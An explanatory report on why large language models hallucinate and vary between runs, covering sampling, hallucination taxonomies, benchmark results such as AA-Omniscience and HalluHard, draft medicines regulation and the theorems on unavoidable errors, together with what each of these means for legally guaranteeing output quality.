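# Hallucination and run-to-run variation in large language models, and whether output quality can be legally guaranteed

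## How a language model produces text, and what a verifiable guarantee requires

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can answer questions, summarise documents, write software and operate other programs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. These models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false or not supported by their supposed source but read as fluently as the rest of the text. They can also give different answers to the same prompt, which engineers call non-determinism or run-to-run variation. Both problems matter to a buyer, insurer or regulator who wants a promise about quality that an outsider can check.

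### From prompt to text

An LLM processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which all come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model uses the tokens so far (the context) to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Another piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the context, and the calculation repeats for the next token.

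Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. A customer-service assistant has the context "refund order please" and a vocabulary of only four tokens, each standing for an action. The probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the decoder draws.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
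|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which here is the order lookup. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model denies the customer's request in about one run in fifty; at 2, it does so in about one in thirteen. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely token. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers the setting usually switches to greedy decoding.

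Each chosen token joins the context, so one different draw early in an answer can change everything after it. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Sampled text is therefore repeatable if the seed, model, context and computing conditions all match. These may not all match in a hosted service, which can return different answers even under greedy decoding because the way servers group customers' requests can affect the numerical results.

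Customers of some leading models cannot choose greedy decoding. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and does not return token probabilities. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says that the temperature for this Anthropic model, which AWS also offers, must be 1.0 or left unset.

Nothing in this loop checks whether a statement is true. The probabilities measure how well a token fits the context, given the model's training, so the model produces true statements only to the extent that they are also likely. A supplier also could not read every possible answer in advance. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token passage has up to 9.5 × 10^93 versions.

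### Right answers and repeatable answers

Whether an answer is right and whether it is the same each time are separate questions. Take a factual question that any reader can settle: how many Ds are there in DEEPSEEK? There is one. Five runs of a model might go in any of these ways:

| Behaviour | Answers over five runs |
|---|---|
| Stable and right | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Stable and wrong | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
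| Unstable and sometimes right | 1, 3, 1, 1, 2 |
| Unstable and always wrong | 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 |

These runs are invented, but the last pattern is real. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, the question in ten independent trials, and every answer was 2 or 3. They also asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

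Asking again exposes the two unstable patterns, because conflicting answers cannot all be right. It cannot distinguish a stable truth from a stable falsehood, and stable falsehoods are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as "self-consistent" when a model's greedy answer and 15 further samples all gave substantively the same wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors, but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

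Those models date from 2024, but newer ones show the pattern too. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to select genes from a table of gene statistics by set criteria, running each request ten times. A standard statistics program supplied the reference answer. On one task, ranking borderline genes, each model returned an identical list in all ten runs. Riasat scored the overlap with the reference from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (the same list). Gemini scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and Claude scored 0.00. This is good evidence that getting the same answer ten times does little to show that the answer is correct. The experiment is a poor guide to which model is better, because it used a single dataset and a model can score zero by returning an empty list.

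"The same" also needs a definition. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes bitwise, semantic and distributional stability. The replies "1" and "one" consist of different bits but mean the same thing. A model that answers correctly in 80% of runs this month and 80% next month is distributionally stable, even though nobody can predict whether its next answer will be correct.

### What an outside assessor needs

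*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that technical standards depend on methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results. A promise about an LLM therefore needs five things: a stated property, a test that independent assessors would score the same way, a threshold, an identified and fixed version of the system, and grounds for extending the test results to real use. *Annex 22*, a draft European text on AI in medicines manufacturing, went out for consultation in 2025 and illustrates these requirements. It comes from PIC/S, a cooperation scheme among medicines inspectorates. The draft excludes LLMs from critical uses, but its tests would suit any model.

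A guarantee must name a property that someone can test, such as "states the return deadline given in the shop's policy", rather than "high quality". The draft annex asks manufacturers to describe a model's intended use in detail, including rare kinds of input, and to define the measures of performance before acceptance testing begins. For an LLM, the guarantee must also cover abstention (refusing to answer) because, as Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. A promise of few errors is therefore of little use unless it also specifies how often the system will answer.

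Assessors can easily count letters or compare a list with a reference, but deciding whether a summary is fair is much harder. The draft annex calls for a process that makes the reference answers very likely to be correct, such as independent verification by several experts. Because outputs vary from run to run, a second laboratory that repeats the test will not get the same ones. Bisconti and Galisai therefore define reproducibility as stability of the measured properties under controlled variation, rather than as identical outputs. Laboratories would report confidence intervals and the variance they saw between runs, so two laboratories could agree on an error rate even though their outputs differed.

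Technical analysis cannot determine how low that rate must be. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot either, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They leave thresholds to each sector. The draft annex requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory must know how well its present process performs.

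A test result also applies only to the system that the assessor tested, which includes the instructions, documents and tools around the model as well as the model itself. Customers of a hosted service depend on the supplier to keep the model unchanged. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-handling bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without changing their names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI also regularly updates chat-latest, a name that points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. Suppliers do offer fixed versions, but for a limited time. On its *Claude Fable 5* page, Anthropic promises only that it will not retire the model, released in June 2026, before 9 June 2027. A five-year warranty tied to that version could easily outlast it.

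Test results may not hold in use, because customers will ask questions that were not in the test and phrase familiar ones differently. When Riasat reworded one request, Gemini's two lists of genes scored an overlap of 0.08, though each wording gave stable results when repeated. The rewording also shifted the emphasis between two statistical criteria, so some change was reasonable. The draft annex calls for sufficient test data that represent the full range of intended use and that developers have not used in training. Once the model is in operation, the manufacturer must keep checking that real inputs still fall within the range it tested.

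### Three kinds of guarantee

Suppose a retailer buys an assistant that tells customers how long they have to return goods. The supplier could promise three different things.

A per-output guarantee is a promise that each individual output is correct:

> Every return deadline that the Assistant states to a customer shall be correct under the Retailer's policy in force on that day.

One wrong date breaches this clause. Anyone who has the policy can check a given answer afterwards, but testing a sample beforehand cannot establish that every future answer will be right. A supplier may still sign the clause and pay for each failure, but agreeing to pay does not show that there will be no failures.

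An error-rate guarantee is a promise that errors stay below a stated frequency under stated conditions:

> Each quarter, two independent assessors will mark 1,000 deadline enquiries, drawn at random from conversations with version 3.2, against the policy. No more than 10 of these enquiries shall have received a wrong deadline, and no more than 50 shall have received no answer.

This wording meets all five requirements, and the random sample of real conversations ties it to actual use. It gives nothing to the individual customer who received a wrong date. The overall rate can also hide changes in which answers are wrong. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) cites earlier findings that models with similar overall scores can behave inconsistently on individual inputs, so two quarters with nine errors each may contain entirely different errors. It is arguably worse if the assistant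 always gets the deadline for one rare product wrong, because every buyer of that product receives a false answer while the overall rate stays within the limit. A retailer who worries about this can ask for separate limits by product group.

A process guarantee is a promise that the supplier carried out stated steps of design, testing, warning and monitoring:

> Before releasing a new version, the Supplier shall run the agreed tests and record the results. It shall tell users that answers may be wrong, and shall review reported errors every month.

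An auditor can verify this from records without judging any answers, so it is the easiest of the three to enforce. It is also the weakest, because a supplier can follow every step and still deliver a poor product. Much of the scheme that Bisconti and Galisai propose for European law is of this kind, including risk analysis, logs and a structured argument linking each claim to its evidence. They say that the scheme would not guarantee perfect behaviour.

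### The disputed claim

Some hold that hallucination and variation rule out guarantees for LLMs. The theoretical case starts from proofs that no model can answer every question without error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) presents one such argument, that for any computable LLM, one can construct a set of true answers that the model's answers contradict. The survey concludes that a model cannot eliminate its hallucinations by internal means, and warns against deploying LLMs beyond their capabilities.

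The draft Annex 22 would exclude any model that might give different answers to identical inputs from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It names LLMs among the excluded models. Read strictly, the rule would exclude a model whose wording varied even if its answers were always correct. It would allow a model that consistently gave the same wrong answer, but the accuracy tests that follow should catch that.

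Others hold that these problems rule out only the per-output guarantee. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a framework for banks, accepts that hallucinations cannot be eliminated and treats them as a risk that an institution can systematically reduce. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that in the worst case no signal inside a model can certify that a statement is true, but leaves room for a narrower promise: "What can be certified is support." The retailer mostly needs its assistant's answers to be supported by the written policy.

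Medicines regulators have not settled the question. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) found support in its 2025 consultation for possibly allowing LLMs, and scheduled an expert workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 on how the annex might accommodate models with variable output. The hardest cases are those where a single undetected error could injure a patient, because even a carefully verified low average error rate may not be good enough. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* notice lists questions for the workshop, including whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for LLMs under any combination of safeguards and human oversight.

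## Kinds of hallucination and how often current models produce them

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination, so a promise that a model will not hallucinate means little until the parties define the term. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a review covering fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. Most definitions compare the output with a reference, such as a supplied document, the model's training data or the facts of the world, and treat a mismatch as a hallucination. The choice of reference determines what evidence would prove an error and whether a customer could obtain it.

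### One invented citation under six schemes

Suppose a lawyer gives an assistant a file of ten judgments and asks whether a shop must honour a return deadline it posted on its website. The assistant cites *Hartwell v. Pemberton Stores*, supposedly a 2011 ruling by a federal appeals court. No such case exists, and nothing in the file mentions it.

Researchers could classify hallucinations in at least six ways. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) summarises schemes by Ji and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Farquhar and colleagues. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by Augenstein and colleagues and on HalluLens, a benchmark that Bang and colleagues published in 2025. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) introduces a typology for law.

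| Scheme | What it separates | Label for *Hartwell* | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic: contradicts the source. Extrinsic: the source cannot confirm it | Extrinsic | The file |
| Huang and colleagues | Factuality errors conflict with the world. Faithfulness errors conflict with the instructions or supplied context | Factuality error, and also a faithfulness error if the lawyer asked for cases from the file only | Court records for the first, the request and the file for the second |
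| HalluLens | Intrinsic: unsupported by the supplied material. Extrinsic: unsupported by what the model should have learned in training | Intrinsic if the answer should rest on the file, otherwise extrinsic | The file, or the training data |
| Augenstein and colleagues | Factuality concerns truth about the world. Hallucination is a separate matter of support | Fails on both counts | Court records, plus whatever evidence the model should have used |
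| Farquhar and colleagues | Confabulations change arbitrarily between runs. Other hallucinations do not | Confabulation if other runs cite other non-existent cases | Repeated runs, plus court records |
| Dahl and colleagues | Conflict with the prompt, with the training data or with the facts of the world | Conflict with the facts of the world | Court records |

Ji's scheme and HalluLens define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. Under Ji's scheme, the *Hartwell* citation is extrinsic because the ten judgments neither confirm nor contradict it. Under HalluLens, as Agnimo and colleagues apply it, the citation is intrinsic if the lawyer wanted an answer based on the file. Whether a contract that limited "extrinsic hallucinations" covered this citation would depend on which definition the drafters had in mind.

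Under Ji's scheme, an assessor needs only the file and doesn't have to establish whether the case is real. Two laboratories could probably score such a test the same way. However, a real ruling from outside the file would get the same label as *Hartwell*.

Errors defined by comparison with training data are much harder to prove, because customers of most leading models cannot inspect that data. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, object that a model may have learned from other sources, so a conflict with a Wikipedia article does not establish a conflict with the training data. Under this definition, a false statement may also not count as a hallucination. Dahl and colleagues give the example that a model trained on the Harry Potter books should answer "Tom Marvolo Riddle" when asked for Voldemort's real name. The same answer from a model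 trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* would be a hallucination, because nothing in its training supports it. Similarly, if the training data included a web page that described *Hartwell* as a real case, repeating the claim would not count as a hallucination, even though the lawyer would be no better off.

A statement can therefore be true but unsupported, or supported but false, which is why factuality and hallucination are treated as different concepts. The first would happen if the assistant cited a genuine ruling that was not in the file, and the second if it accurately repeated a misprint in one of the ten judgments. A warranty against "hallucinations" that does not specify which of these defects it covers could lead to disputes over both.

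An error counts as a confabulation only if it varies between runs of the same prompt. If every run cites *Hartwell*, the error is a stable falsehood. Niimi notes that semantic entropy, the detection method Farquhar and colleagues built on this idea, misses these consistent errors.

Dahl and colleagues consider misstatements of the law the most alarming kind of error for lawyers. They are less concerned about departures from the training data, since a legal argument may be useful precisely because it is new. They also point out that reducing one kind of hallucination can increase another. If the lawyer had written "explain how *Hartwell* helps my client", a model that complied would have been faithful to the prompt but factually wrong. A supplier may therefore be unable to promise low rates of every kind at once.

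### Altered sources and the reader's part

*Hartwell* is easy to catch because a search for its name should find nothing. Niimi studied a less obvious problem by asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The request was deliberately hard to satisfy, since most of the well-known papers on these topics appeared at conferences. The prompt also required the models to fill in every field, so they could not answer "I don't know".

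When reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering) was switched off or set to a minimum, the models mostly broke the rule. Real works that were not journal articles made up 74.8% of GPT-5.2's suggestions and 66.0% of Gemini's. With more reasoning, these shares fell to 13.2% and 26.0%, but the models now altered the details of 11–13% of their entries so that real papers looked like journal articles, and invented another 11–12%. In legal work, an altered entry would be a real case cited with the wrong court or year, which a clause promising only that every cited case exists would not cover.

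Müller and colleagues raise a different objection, that all these schemes classify the text and leave out the reader. A hedged error that the reader notices receives the same label as a confident one that the reader acts on. *Hartwell* does little harm if the citation is marked as unconfirmed in the answer and the lawyer looks it up, but the consequences could be serious if the lawyer puts it in a court filing.

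One alternative is the System Hallucination Scale, a questionnaire in which users rate ten statements about accuracy, sources, coherence, deceptive presentation and response to correction. The ratings are converted to scores from −1 to +1. In a trial with 193 people and 386 evaluations, the scores were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for the reliability of sources and 0.09 for honest presentation. The organisers had designed the sessions to provoke hallucinations, and nobody checked whether the answers were true. The scale therefore measures perceived reliability and cannot supply the error rate needed for a warranty.

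The objection still matters when deciding what to put in a contract. A supplier might reduce harm by displaying sources and doubts more clearly, without changing the error rate. But as Müller and colleagues put it, "a citation is easier to display than to verify", so these changes might instead increase harm.

### Short factual questions: AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests whether models know facts and whether they decline to answer when they do not. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones and kept those that were difficult for leading models. The models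 work without documents or web search and are told that declining is better than a wrong answer.

Another model then grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three published measures are:

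accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a right one and an abstention carries no penalty, whereas ordinary accuracy scoring rewards guessing.

Scores have risen quickly. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it first on the original questions with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised set, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

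### Why a hallucination rate is not an error rate

The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience is easy to misread because its denominator excludes every question the model got right. A very knowledgeable model can have a high rate if it guesses at the few questions it cannot answer.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the original questions. The hallucination rate applies only to the 32.8% of questions that the model did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions (72.6% of 32.8%). The model attempted 93.4% of the questions, so it got 67.2% right, 23.8% wrong and 2.4% partially right, and declined 6.6%.

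The table below applies the same arithmetic to other models. Its last two columns and Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are calculated from the published figures. Fable 5.2's index (67) is its accuracy (79%) minus its share of wrong answers, so that share must be 12%.

| Model and question set | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers graded right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
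| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high), original | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5, original | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, revised | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than half that of Claude Fable 5, but it answered the same share of questions wrongly and only a quarter as many correctly. A buyer who chose Haiku for its low rate would therefore not have received fewer false answers. More than half of Haiku's definite answers were wrong.

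The published rankings also give upper limits on how often other leading models were right or wrong. When GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the original questions, the three most accurate models were all Claude models, and the lowest of the three answered 65% correctly. Astra therefore answered at most about 65% of questions correctly and at most about 21% incorrectly.

The two Gemini 4 versions each gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, because the 4% rate is a share of only those they did not get right. Neither version is in the top three on the index, where third place scored 64, so neither can have answered much more than 65% of questions correctly. On at least a third of the questions, each version declined to answer or gave an answer that was not fully correct.

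Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose one of the Gemini versions was right on 60% of questions, which would make it wrong on 1.6%. With one point off for each wrong answer, as in the index, it would score 58 and Claude Fable 5.2 would score 67. With five points off, it would score 52 and Fable 5.2 would score 19. The harsher penalty might suit a hospital better than a shop that mainly wants its customers' questions answered.

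### Long answers with citations: HalluLens and HalluHard

People often ask for explanations, which are harder to grade than single facts. HalluLens includes both. Agnimo and colleagues describe three of its tasks: short questions drawn from Wikipedia, long answers that a grading model splits into claims and checks against Wikipedia, and questions about things that do not exist, where the model should reject the premise. The score for long answers combines precision (the share of claims that are supported) and recall (the number of supported claims relative to a quota, which Agnimo and colleagues set at 32), so a model cannot score well by writing very little. For example, an answer with eight claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of only 8/32, and scores 0.4 out of 1.

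Fan and colleagues argue that many factuality tests have become too easy because they cover well-documented topics. On one earlier test of long answers, GPT-5 models reached a hallucination rate of about 1% even without web search. Fan and colleagues' benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Half of the questions about research papers come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each of the model's first two answers, a second model playing the user writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

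A grading system then extracts claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. It checks whether the reference exists with the right details, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. One model correctly cited a paper on a test called SimpleQA, but said the test's questions were time-sensitive, whereas the paper requires answers that do not change over time. To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation-based fields and sampled up to five claims per answer. For programming, they graded whole responses, looking for software packages, functions or options that do not exist.

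| Hallucination rate (%) | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Web search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

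Search was much better at preventing bad references than at preventing unsupported claims. On research questions, it reduced GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of the model's claims still lacked support in the source it cited. Claude's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to PDFs, which the models could not open directly from search results. With search, the lawyer would get fewer invented cases like *Hartwell*, but still many real cases that do not support the argument.

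HalluHard counts a true claim with the wrong source attached as a hallucination, so these percentages mostly measure faithfulness to the cited source, not the share of statements that are false. Two postgraduates independently checked about 120 claims from ten research answers, and the grading system agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of judgments about whether the source supported the claim. That is a substantial margin of error for a measured rate of 30%. Both models also date from late 2025 and have newer successors. Current models may well do better, since the average rate fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

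In the three citation-based fields, hallucination rates rose in later turns of the conversations, apparently because models built on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about fictitious papers and artworks and others about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about the fictitious items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave a few traces in the training data, enough to encourage a guess. A model that rejects a question about *Hartwell* may still invent details of a little-known ruling that does exist.

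### From benchmark scores to a customer's error rate

Benchmarks are good for comparing models on the same questions under the same conditions. Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times for a sample of models and found that the index barely changed. With 6,000 questions, variation in individual answers largely averages out. There is also some evidence that the rankings do not come from memorised answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Artificial Analysis published 600 of the questions at launch and kept the rest private. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, scores on those should be noticeably higher. When the revised version launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared public and private scores for 86 models and found an average difference of 0.2 points.

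Figures from a developer's own tests can be much harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The stated hallucination rate was 4.2% at first on 3 September, 2% later that day, and 4.2% again by the following evening. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. Variation of that size could explain the whole difference between 2% and 4.2%.

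Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation does not give the number of test items, which affects how precisely the error rate can be estimated. If Astra made 21 errors on 500 independent items, its rate would be 4.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.8% to 6.3%. With 210 errors on 5,000 items, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 3.7% to 4.8%. Only the larger test would give some assurance to a buyer who wanted a limit of 5%.

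Even a large, well-documented benchmark does not measure the error rate a particular customer will see. Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models by reliability may not hold in other settings or for questions of different difficulty. They chose hard questions and withheld search tools, so a retailer whose assistant is given the returns policy should see far fewer errors. Other customers could see more errors than a benchmark suggests, for example in long conversations about obscure subjects.

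The mix of questions can matter as much as the choice of model. Dahl and colleagues found that 2023 models did better on recent and prominent cases than on obscure ones. Suppose a current model gives wrong answers to 2% of questions about well-known cases and 40% of questions about obscure ones. A law firm would see an overall error rate of 3.9% if 5% of its questions were about obscure cases, and 21% if half were.

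## Mathematical results on whether errors can be eliminated

Several groups of researchers have tried to determine by mathematical proof whether every possible model must make errors. A benchmark can't answer this because it only shows errors in the models it tests. The theorems make different assumptions about the model, its training data and the questions it faces, and each theorem applies only to products that fit its assumptions.

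### Facts that appear once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies facts that follow no pattern. One of its examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that never saw the post cannot work out what she ate. By contrast, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison.

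The proof considers an easy case for the model, in which every training document is true and the world does not change. Kalai and Vempala also assume that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that the training data do not indicate which unseen statements are true. Finally, they assume that the model is calibrated, which here means that the probability with which it generates a statement matches, on average, how often such statements occur in real text.

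The argument relies on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much is missing from a sample. Suppose ten training posts report six different lunches. One lunch appears three times, two appear twice and three appear once. Three of the ten posts report a lunch that appears only once, so about 30% of future posts should report a lunch not in the sample. A calibrated model must therefore give about 30% of its probability to lunches that are not in its training data. It cannot distinguish the real ones from the rest, and nearly all are not real, so about 30% of its output will be false.

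The general result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, C is the degree of miscalibration, F is the number of possible true statements, H is the number of possible false statements, and n is the number of training documents. If the training documents are a million posts, half of which report facts that appear only once, and there are a million possible false statements for every true one, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 49% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.3, the minimum would fall to 19%.

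Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers follow the initial training (pretraining) with post-training, which can reduce hallucinations but worsen calibration. The theorem also does not imply that models must make errors on facts that appear many times in the training data. Titles of books and articles usually do, so invented references must have other causes, such as limited model capacity. The same probably applies to an invented ruling like *Hartwell*, at least in areas of law where courts and commentators cite the real cases repeatedly.

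### Recognising errors and generating them

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extend this result by comparing text generation with a yes-or-no test. Half the statements in the test are true and come from the same source as the training data. The other half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take the test: it accepts a statement if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. The two error rates are then related as follows:

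generation error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of real text.

A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to false output. If it accepts a falsehood, it must generate that falsehood with a probability above 1/E. If it rejects some truths, calibration still requires it to give all the rejected statements together about as much probability as they have in real text. The truths among them can have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

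Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after pretraining. If δ were large, just scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down could improve its training score, and training tends to produce such easy improvements.

Birthdays show how the bound works. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The singleton rate, s, is the share of training examples that give the only answer in the data to a particular question. For N training examples, again with a probability of at least 99%:

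error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If there are 100 million examples and 20% are singletons, a calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time, so the 18% bound can't be raised much. Unlike the 2023 theorem, this one covers models that respond to prompts and sometimes answer "I don't know".

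Other errors come from a poor model and disappear with a better one. Older "trigram" models predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", such a model will be wrong at least half the time, because its only input in both cases is "out of". The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK are a similar error. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as four tokens (D/EEP/SEE/K), while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells it out and counts correctly.

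The bound applies to base models, which have only gone through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates, by having it use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. That system would not be calibrated. Commercial assistants also go through post-training, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. The theorem therefore helps explain where hallucinations come from, but does not set a minimum error rate for a finished product.

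### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training can reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of how benchmarks grade answers. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the other gave only partial credit for abstaining.

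They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists it as 2, which does not match its own formula.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a 3-point penalty | Better choice with the penalty |
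|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

The AA-Omniscience index deducts one point for each error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. A hospital that wanted answers only at 90% confidence would need a penalty of nine points per error. An assessor could also vary the threshold and check whether the model's accuracy and error rate change as they should. This check requires only the model's answers, so it would work for products such as GPT-6 Astra that do not reveal token probabilities.

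The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but grading may not be the main reason hallucinations persist, because a count of benchmarks does not show how strongly they influence developers' training decisions.

### Truths built to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats an LLM as a computable function, which here means a program that always finishes and gives one answer to each prompt. A second function, the "ground truth", gives the only correct answer to each prompt, and any mismatch between the two counts as a hallucination. The paper makes no assumption about calibration.

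Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from the 19th-century mathematician Georg Cantor. List all the models and all the prompts, and write down every answer. Then go down the diagonal of the table and define the truth as something other than the answer there:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
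| Truth, by construction | no | no | yes |

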